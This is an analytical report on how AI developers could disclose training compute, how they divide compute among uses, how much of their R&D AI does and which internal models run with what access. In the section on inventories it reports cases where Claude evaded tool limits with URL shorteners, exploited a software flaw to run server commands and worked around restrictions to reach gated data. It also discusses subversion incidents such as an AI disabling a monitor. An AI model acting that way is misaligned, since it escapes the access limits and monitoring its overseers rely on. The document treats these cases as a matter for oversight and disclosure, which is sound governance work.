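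Casper and colleagues illustrate the first principle with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. They conclude that the real cost was much greater. The difference is hard to estimate because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, whose cost should be counted only once. The example shows that a total is of little use to readers unless they know what it covers.

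The third principle is the most doubtful of the seven. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because people often can't separate safety techniques from those that make a model more capable, and one technique can do both. Casper and colleagues know about this problem and want developers to give an auditable justification for each exemption. A disclosure can handle it more simply by listing safety training on its own line and including it in the total. The exemption is useful only where crossing a threshold burdens the developer.

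The two papers also disagree about discarded work. Erben and colleagues would ignore it because, they argue, experiments add to general knowledge and not to one model. Casper and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and keep the best. A small experiment may improve every model a company trains for years. But if the company trains four full-size candidates and releases the strongest, the compute spent on the other three also went into producing that model, and a report that covers only the released model leaves out three quarters of the total.

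### What to report about a run

An itemised report avoids most of these arguments, because readers can add up the items under whichever rule they prefer. The report below covers the run in the worked example, with invented dates and one abandoned attempt added. It assumes 20% utilisation for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, because chips spend more time waiting for memory when they generate text.

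| Phase | Dates | Chips | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | October 1 to December 26, 2025 | 10,000 | 20.9 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Abandoned pretraining run | December 10 to 21, 2025 | 20,000 | 5.8 million | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining | January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 6.0 × 10²⁵ (arithmetic), 6.2 × 10²⁵ (hardware) |
| Reinforcement learning | April 6 to July 1, 2026 | 20,000 | 41.8 million | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

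The breakdown by phase is the most valuable part. Operations in different phases don't contribute equally to what a model can do, so a reader who wants to judge capability needs to see them separately. A breakdown also shows changes in a company's methods that the total alone wouldn't show, such as when next year's model uses three times as much reinforcement learning but the same total compute. Pretraining accounts for 53% of the operations in the table but only 39% of the GPU-hours, so a developer that is free to choose its unit can make a phase look larger or smaller.

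Start and end dates let a reader check a claimed pause against the run and distinguish the end of training from the release. They also help the reader check the other figures. Large runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a developer that reports eight months for a normal amount of compute has probably either paused training or left something out. Start and end dates don't reveal gaps within the run, so the report also needs to list the days on which training was halted.

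The hardware entry should give the type and number of chips, the number format and the utilisation. Without these, outsiders cannot repeat the hardware calculation. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer should report each period separately and add up the results, as the European Commission recommends.

Readers can learn more about the company than about the model from failed and abandoned runs. The abandoned attempt in the table used 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 14% as much as the successful run, and occupied 20,000 chips for twelve days. The Forum's rules would leave it out. If the company had told the public in December that it wasn't training a new frontier model, this line of the table would show that the claim was false. Reporting failures also makes it harder for a company to restart a run under a new name and report only the second half.

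A parent model is one that a developer starts from or that the new model learns from. A model distilled from a parent can need little training compute because the parent used a lot. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its parent's performance with about 3% of the parent's training compute, according to a joint post by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a much larger one called Behemoth. A report should name each parent, give its training compute and say what it was used for. It shouldn't simply add the parent's compute to the new model's, because a company that distils five small models from one big one would then count the big one five times.

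Companies that build on other people's models need to know the original model's training compute too. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a second company had done the reinforcement learning in the example, it would have added 3 × 10²⁵ to a base that took 7.5 × 10²⁵. That is over the limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵, but the second company could only know this if the first had published its figure.

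The size of the training data is the last input to the arithmetic method. The developer should give both the number of distinct tokens and the number the model processed, since repeated passes add compute without adding new text. It should also say how much of the text was synthetic. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget. However, phi-4 is known for using an unusual amount of synthetic data.

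### Training compute as a guide to capability

Most people who ask for a FLOP figure want to know how capable the model is. The figure for pretraining is a decent guide. Erben and colleagues chart 231 language models and show that those trained with more compute generally predict text better. When the EU was drafting its law, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the total was close to the pretraining figure, but the gap between them has since grown.

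Better methods have weakened the link between compute and capability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by training it on carefully made synthetic problems, which used only about 2% more compute. This is one narrow test, and Erben and colleagues note that small models still seem less flexible across subjects. But better methods mean that 10²⁵ FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023, so a reader can't compare the figures for two models without knowing when each was trained.

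Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, has had a bigger effect. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where GPT-4o had scored 48%. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Both claims rest on guesses, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

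The training FLOP figure also does not capture gains made at inference. A model can perform better if it has more time to reason, or if the developer gives it tools such as a web browser or somewhere to run code, and none of this adds to its training compute.

GPT-5 shows these effects combined. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

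Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training can replace about nine-tenths of pretraining for the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training does about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. It calls the tenfold saving a rough figure that depends on the test. Ranking the two GPT models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

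That estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So whether GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 depends on which work is counted. Epoch AI also expected the drop in compute for the final training run to be temporary, since reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining.

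People who defend compute thresholds accept most of this. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to pick out models for closer examination, not to determine how dangerous they are. Training compute is practical for this because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet, and an auditor can check the amount afterwards. Small companies and universities also almost never reach the threshold. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI come to a similar view in their joint post after listing the weaknesses, because the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that use the most compute.

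This is a good reply, and it means the figure can be less accurate, since a filter can put GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order as long as it catches both. But the threshold still has to be set at the right level. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵, as Rijo reports, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens more would pass it within months. Erben and colleagues think a filter should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

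By outside estimates, though, a higher threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while catching some larger models that performed no better. Epoch AI estimates that these leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which outsiders usually put at about 2 × 10²⁵, so they would fall below 6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its totals, so some of them might have passed the threshold under a wider count. European regulators could still have designated the missed models, because the AI Act lets them designate a model below the threshold, but they would have needed some other reason to look at them.

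## Reporting how compute is divided among uses

A report that covered only the final training runs of released models would leave out most of a developer's compute use. The best public evidence concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development (R&D) that year went to final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments (smaller runs that test how a method behaves as models grow), synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. Running models for users, known as inference, cost another $1.8 billion. Final runs therefore took about 7% of the $6.8 billion total, inference 26% and other R&D 66%.

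The estimate uses spending as a stand-in for compute. That works for OpenAI in 2024 because, as Epoch AI explains, the company owned few chips, so its spending covered nearly all the compute it used. The R&D figure is less certain. It comes from press reports that list $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", a cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI says it isn't entirely clear what the second item means. The two items add up to $4 billion rather than $5 billion, though even if $4 billion is right, final runs were only an eighth of R&D compute. A bigger limitation is that the estimate covers one company in one year, and OpenAI's split may look very different in 2026.

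Compute spent on experiments matters because experiments produce better methods. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers a company that delays its large training runs but keeps experimenting. It builds up a "software overhang", a stock of improvements it hasn't used yet. When the delayed runs finally start, its models could improve suddenly, and in the meantime someone could steal the improvements. Figures for training runs alone would show that the company had slowed down, even though its research had continued as before. Lifland therefore wants companies to report regularly how they divide all their compute, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

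### From a log of every job to a published split

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen described how a company could produce such a report, though they published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail. Their method starts with a database of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window, the person or account responsible, and other information that depends on the job.

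| Type of job | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; the jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model; number of tokens; transcript; the jobs it is checking |

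The log leaves out the transcript where the company has agreed not to retain the data.

The log links jobs because AI agents now start much of the work. An agent might use five GPU-hours to write an experiment that then uses ten thousand. Without the link, the first job would look like routine office use and nobody could tell where the second came from. The training column is there because a conversation with a customer counts as serving customers, but if the company later trains a model on it, the compute also helped to build the next model.

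The company then converts its GPU-hours to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. Dean (2025) says in *Compute Forecast* that this measure is most directly relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference. The proxy may be getting weaker. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. If a new chip is worth 2.5 H100s for training and 4.5 for running agents, a company that picks whichever ratio matches the job can move 1,000 of these chips from training to inference and raise their total from 2,500 to 4,500 H100-equivalents without buying anything. Using one fixed ratio per chip prevents this. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, so readers could at least see if one changed.

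AI classifiers and people would then label each job as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports these activities.

A job log doesn't record idle chips, so the company also has to estimate its idle compute: spare chips on standby, downtime, and new racks that haven't started work. The simplest way is to subtract the logged hours from the total hours the fleet could have run. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could run for 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million, or 7%, were idle. This remainder would also include hours from any job that someone kept out of the log,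 so an unexplained rise in idle compute is worth asking about.

Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish the result every two weeks, along with the method, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error rate. The company would also publish descriptions of about 30 projects it classed as non-capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

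Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could keep the report's error around 6% even if companies tried hard to game the system. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the report could easily show capabilities research falling from two thirds of compute to a fifth, but not whether safety research had grown from 4% to 6%.

### What a slowdown would look like

Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company working at full speed and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down.

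| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% in the second column is the difference between the 20% they give for all capabilities work and the 19% for capabilities research. They describe the 2% in the first column as part of the 19% for customers, but the shares only add up to 100% if the 2% is counted separately. Under the proposal, all capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and most of the freed chips go to customers. This makes the proposal easier for a company to accept, since it can earn money from the chips it takes away from research.

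Percentage shares can hide growth in compute, however. Suppose the company's fleet grows 2.6 times in a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for compute capacity. If it used 100 units of compute before the slowdown, 66 went to capabilities. A year later it has 260 units, and 20% of that is 52. The share has fallen by 70%, but the amount of capabilities compute has fallen by only 21%. After a second year at the same rate, the company would be using 135 units for capabilities, about twice as much as before the slowdown, and its published share would still be 20%.

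The report therefore must include the total in H100-equivalents, or at least an index of how the total has changed. Lifland also thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI development would require auditors to verify both a company's stock of chips and how it divides them. Dean and Larsen prefer to cap the share of compute used for capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly speeding up the development of their successors) by about a year.

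Checking other kinds of slowdown would require different categories. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional slowdown, in which policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from those activities to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Dean and Larsen's categories would be too coarse to check this, because a company could cut the risky automated research and expand other capabilities research by the same amount, or do the reverse, and report 64% either way. The report would need a separate line for the automated research, as well as staff numbers, which a compute log doesn't contain.

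### What Anthropic's 12% measures

Anthropic has published figures on how it divided its compute during the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. About 6% of its compute for AI R&D went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations in that category.

Anthropic gave a second figure, about 12%, which news outlets interpreted in three ways. The Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives the most common reading, that 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D went to safety. Infobae, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, give the same reading. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven R&D made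 up 12% of all R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation, not safety. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

These readings give very different results. If Anthropic had used 150 units of compute that week, 100 of them on R&D, safety work would have taken 6 units. Bloomberg's wording, read literally, would put it between 9 and 18 units, all of them for monitoring. EconoTimes' reading would put AI-driven research at 12 units, and the second figure would not show how many of those served safety.

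Globes' reading is probably right. Four of the six accounts share it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all describe the same post. Bloomberg's phrase "depending on the type of research being done" is better evidence. It fits a comparison between AI-driven research and research as a whole, so Ghaffary seems to have had the same comparison in mind and left out the denominator. EconoTimes' version appeared more than five weeks after the post.

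If the common reading is right, 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research went to safety. That compute can't exceed the total for safety work, which was 6% of all R&D compute, so AI-driven research used at most half of R&D compute. If it used a quarter, it accounted for half of all safety compute, and the safety share of the remaining research was 4%. A reader of EconoTimes would conclude that AI-driven research used 12% of Anthropic's research compute, while a reader of Globes could conclude only that it used no more than about half.

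Safety research's share of compute may be higher in AI-driven research because large training runs, which use a huge amount of compute, may mostly count as human-led and so lower the safety share elsewhere. The higher share therefore doesn't show that AI systems prefer safety research or that Anthropic steers them toward it. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that a share of compute therefore doesn't directly measure the overall effort on safety.

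The denominator also matters when readers compare companies. In Dean and Larsen's full-speed example, non-capabilities research takes 4% of all compute. Capabilities and non-capabilities research together take 68%, so non-capabilities research is 5.9% of research compute. One company could therefore publish "4%" and another "6%" even if they divide their compute the same way. Neither number is comparable with OpenAI's 20% pledge, which referred to the compute it had secured by July 2023.

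Even "all compute" is ambiguous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own clouds and share the revenue, and Epoch AI says it is debatable whether that capacity belongs in the developer's total. If a company uses 100 units of compute, 66 of them for capabilities, adding 20 units of partners' compute would lower its capabilities share from 66% to 55%.

A share can also rise because the total shrinks. Suppose a company spends 6 of its 100 units of research compute on safety and 40 on one large training run. When the run ends and its chips are switched to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 10%, though the safety team still has only 6 units. A one-week snapshot like Anthropic's can't show whether this is happening. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which will help if it keeps the definitions the same and says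 which large runs were under way.

### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

Deciding what belongs in the numerator is much harder than calculating the denominator, which just requires good record-keeping. For example, a project might train a model to find flaws in another model's reasoning. Staff can use it to catch a model that is trying to deceive them, or to grade answers during reinforcement learning, which makes the next model better at reasoning. The project uses the same chips, code and data for both.

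Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative. That rule covers only ties, so a company following it could presumably count a project that is mostly about safety as safety work, even if the project also makes models somewhat more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such a project as capabilities work because it has some positive effect on capabilities. Under their rule, Anthropic's 6% could stay the same or fall but not rise, so the figure is conservative only compared with what a looser rule would give.

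Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give criteria for a definition that would be used to limit companies' capabilities work. Cutting compute for the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the label. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful the activity is.

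A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all three tests. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it would leave companies no room to do more safety research under a limit. They also want outsiders to keep getting access to the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. So they exempt some activities, including narrowly defined safety work and product development. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They don't worry much about activities that use little compute, since these hardly affect the total.

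That last point makes sense for a limit on capabilities but not for a safety share. For example, suppose a company uses 100 million H100-equivalent hours on research in two weeks, and another 50 million on customers, safeguards and idle chips. Of the research hours, 4 million go to work that serves only safety, 93 million to capabilities, and 3 million to the project that finds flaws in reasoning.

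| How the company counts the project | Safety share of research compute | Safety share of all compute | Capabilities share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capabilities | 4% | 2.7% | 96% |
| Half each | 5.5% | 3.7% | 94.5% |
| As safety | 7% | 4.7% | 93% |

Relabelling one project as safety work raises the safety share of research compute from 4% to 7%, an increase of three quarters, but reduces the capabilities share by only about 3% of its value. While capabilities work takes up nearly all research compute, a generous label therefore helps a company that has promised a minimum safety share far more than one that has promised to limit its capabilities share. This is no longer true after a deep cut to capabilities work. If a company may spend only 20% of its compute on capabilities, moving three percentage points out of that category frees up 15% of its allowance.

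Strict labelling could also discourage some of the most valuable safety research, since methods for supervising AI models often make them more useful as well. Under a cap, each hour spent on the project that finds flaws in reasoning is an hour the company can't spend on pure capabilities work, which may be worth more to it commercially. Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow safety work doesn't cover this project, which is deliberately broad.

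As with safety training in a report on a single run, the best solution is to give work that serves both purposes a separate line. The company in the example would report 4% for safety, 3% for work that serves both and 93% for capabilities, and readers could apply whichever rule they liked. This narrows the arguments about where each line begins, but doesn't end them. Someone who suspects the company of exaggerating its safety work knows that the disputed part is at least 3% of research compute, and can ask which projects are in it.

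Dean and Larsen's 30 project descriptions would help with the rest. Projects are drawn in proportion to their compute, so large ones are more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research belongs to capabilities, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Splitting the mislabelled work into many small projects wouldn't help the company much, since each draw would still have a one in ten chance of landing on one of them. If only 1% of the compute is mislabelled, though, the sample will miss it about three times out of four.

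The description is the weak point, because it can be accurate and still omit how the company used a project's results. "Training models to detect flawed reasoning" sounds like safety research, but to judge that label, a reader also needs to know whether the company used the resulting model to train others. The links in the log could show this. A useful description would therefore state what the project produced and which later jobs used it.

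### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Even if a company accurately reports how it divides its compute, its models could improve faster than outsiders expect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. If AI agents design better experiments than people did, 20% of a company's compute could soon produce as much progress as 66% used to. Reports on compute therefore also need some measure of how much of the research AI agents are doing.

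Anthropic built an index to measure how much of its R&D its Claude models carry out. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories, ifeng reports. Claude then studied how staff and agents did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, none of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude led 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was rated as leading a task if it could complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervised.

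The 26% is a share of work, not of compute, so readers can't combine it with the 6% and the 12% unless they know how much compute the tasks used. A task that Claude leads might take an afternoon on eight chips or a month on thousands. Claude also rated its own contribution, so the index would be too high if it overestimated how much it did. If each new version overestimates by more, the trend would be wrong too. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

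Three other measures would help, and companies could collect them without much new equipment. One is the capital share of R&D spending, the part that goes to compute and other capital instead of to people. A company that spends $5 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 83%. If it doubles its compute spending and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 91%. Automating research would raise the share, but so would buying more chips for the same experiments or paying higher prices for chips.

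Records of how researchers spend their time show more clearly than compute shares whether AI has taken over part of their job or they still write the code themselves and just run larger experiments. For example, staff who used to write code might now spend most of the week reviewing what agents wrote. Splitting the hours between safety and capabilities would also show whether automation speeds up one more than the other. It would better reflect safety research that takes a lot of thought but few chips, which a compute share misses. Developers would have to rely on surveys or on software that tracks their staff, and neither is very accurate.

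The third is a count of subversion incidents, in which an AI system works against the people supervising it, for example by disabling a monitor. Along with the amount of work that agents do, this count could help show whether supervision is keeping up. It is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a company that checks more thoroughly will find more incidents. Ten incidents at a company that checks every action could be better news than none at a company that checks one in a thousand.

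Nearly all the public evidence on automated research depends on patchy, voluntary releases by AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET. Anthropic published both its index and its compute figures voluntarily, and it chose the week measured.

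## Reporting which models are running and how many copies

A fleet report lists the models a company is using, what each is doing, how many copies are running and who checks their work. A compute share doesn't show which models are in use. Ten percent of a company's compute could go to a model released a year ago that drafts emails for the sales team, or to an unreleased model that rewrites the company's training code overnight.

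The list has to include unreleased models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. Anthropic recently gave METR access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That interpretation is hard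 to defend when the internal models are included.

### What the inventory lists

Here is part of an inventory for an invented company. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

| Model | Use | Most agents at once | Longest run without a person steering | Access | Work that people review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, unreleased | Research code and experiments | 14,000 | 9 hours | Code, training cluster | 40% of code changes |
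| B, unreleased | Cybersecurity tests | 1,200 | 3 days | Sealed test network | A sample, afterwards |
| A, on sale | Research code | 9,000 | 45 minutes | Code | 90% of code changes |
| A, on sale | Office work | 2,000 | 10 minutes | Email, documents | None |

Each row covers one model in one use, because the same model can be harmless in one job and worrying in another. The peaks in the fourth-to-last column may fall on different days, so readers can't add them up to get the peak for the whole fleet, and the company should report that figure too.

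An average is a poor summary of how long agents run without steering, because the rare long runs matter most. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts from a person's instruction until the agent stops. The summary page *Anthropic Research* says that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. It contrasts this with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and concludes that people give the models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is weak because METR's five hours is how long a person would need, and an agent might do the same work in 40 minutes.

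The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suspects this was because the users had changed, since their number doubled by mid-February and many had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. A fleet-wide figure can therefore fall without any change in the models, which is a good reason to report it separately for each use.

The access column of the inventory is the most likely to be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. But an inventory that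 listed only the access Claude was allowed, such as "web pages, through a restricted tool", would have understated what it actually reached. A good report gives both the access the company granted and the access agents used, as recorded in its logs.

### The framework of Charnock and colleagues

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of questions that such a report should answer. Most of the questions concern the fleet of running models.

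| Category | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to the ones on sale, and where their abilities differ; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; the share of internal inference done by internally deployed models |
| Usage | Kinds of task; whether agents run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
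| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; whether the developer has tested if a model can fool its monitors; scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; behaviours the developer watches for and its planned responses; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are; how often the rules change |

Readers can check the governance answers against the usage answers. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest access to GPU clusters as something a company could prohibit. If the invented company had adopted that rule, the first row of its inventory would show that it was breaking it.

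The share of internal inference is the only item on the list that measures the size of any part of the fleet. Charnock and colleagues place it under capabilities because a model given more compute to work through a problem can do much more than expected from its training compute. Developers could measure it in FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens, and would report an average over the month before publication.

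To calculate it, a developer has to know which models are "internally deployed". The term usually means systems available only to the organisation that develops them, which is how Stix and colleagues use it. The framework from Charnock and colleagues applies it to any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, whether or not the model is also on sale. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining core systems. The framework's definition therefore includes a model on sale that also writes training code and excludes an unreleased model that only sorts office mail, though the second case is rare.

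This definition is better for judging risk because an agent that can alter the next model's training data is equally dangerous whether or not customers can buy it. Charnock and colleagues would call the other group "unreleased models" and treat their risks separately, since outsiders find it particularly hard to learn what those models can do.

However, the definition makes the inference share ambiguous. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on internal inference: 30 on an unreleased model doing research, 50 on a released model writing research code, and 20 on the same released model doing office work. The list of disclosures includes the split between internally deployed models and all others. The internal share is 80% if only privileged work counts, and 100% if everything done by a model that does any privileged work counts. But Charnock and colleagues explain the item as a split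 between internally deployed models and public ones, which would suggest 30%. A developer could defend any of these percentages, so whoever drafts the rule should ask for the three compute amounts, from which readers can calculate the shares.

The monthly average can hide a short burst of use, and it can also miss whole months. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer significantly changes how it uses its internal models. Without an early report, the average covers only one month in three. They admit that "significant change" needs a more concrete definition. One possibility they mention is any change that invalidates the developer's safety case, its published argument that the system is safe to use.

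They pick four priorities for companies that won't answer every question: which behaviours are monitored and what responses are planned, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what the safety mitigations are, and what share of training pipeline changes a human expert reviews. None of these is a count of agents. They considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had been running, but ranked these questions below ones about tasks, autonomy and monitoring.

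That ranking seems right for judging danger, since one agent with unsupervised access to the training code could do more harm than a thousand agents formatting slides. But it doesn't suit every claim. A company that has promised to limit how many copies run before release, or to suspend internal use during a pause, can't show that it kept its promise by describing its monitoring. It needs to report a number, and the choice of what to count matters a great deal.

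### What to count

"Copy" has at least two meanings, a loaded set of a model's parameters and a single running agent. To run a large model, a company loads its parameters onto a group of chips. Each loaded set then serves many agents at the same time, producing a few tokens for each in turn. The number of agents depends on how fast each one runs.

Suppose two companies each run 100,000 identical chips. Each chip produces 500 tokens a second in total, and a loaded copy of the model occupies eight chips. The first company gives each agent 50 tokens a second, and the second gives each agent 20.

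100,000 × 500 ÷ 50 = 1,000,000 agents

100,000 × 500 ÷ 20 = 2,500,000 agents

| Unit | Company with fast agents | Company with slow agents | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded copies | 12,500 | 12,500 | Larger models need more chips per copy |
| Agents running at once | 1 million | 2.5 million | Speed per agent; agents that are waiting |
| Tokens per day | 4.3 trillion | 4.3 trillion | A token from a larger model takes more compute |
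| GPU-hours per day | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | Chips differ in speed |
| Actions per day | 2.2 billion | 2.2 billion | What the company counts as one action |

The last row assumes one action, such as editing a file, for every 2,000 tokens. The example also leaves out that chips usually produce fewer tokens in total when each agent runs faster, so the company with fast agents would in practice have somewhat fewer than a million.

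Both companies do the same amount of work, but a newspaper that compared their agent counts would report that the second had a workforce two and a half times as large. The first company could match the second's count without changing anything on its chips. If it started 2.5 million agents that each spent 60% of their time waiting for an experiment to finish, a million would be producing tokens at any moment, and it could truthfully report either figure.

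The number of agents running at once is still the right unit for a limit on copies, and it helps readers judge how many agents a supervisor has to watch. Actions are the natural unit for oversight, since a monitor approves or blocks them one by one. Tokens and GPU-hours are better for comparing how much work two fleets do. If a company reports agents, tokens and GPU-hours for each model, readers can work out the speed per agent and whether a growing count just means slower agents.

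None of the units covers the experiments that agents launch, so the fleet report has to link to the job log used to calculate the compute shares.

### What companies have published

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for its own agents along with its compute shares. Mint reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary gives over 30,000 for the company, without mentioning the platform. The platform figure is only a minimum for the company, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how many agents run elsewhere. At the invented speeds above, 30,000 agents would occupy either 3,000 or 1,200 chips, so the count is also a poor guide to how much compute they use.

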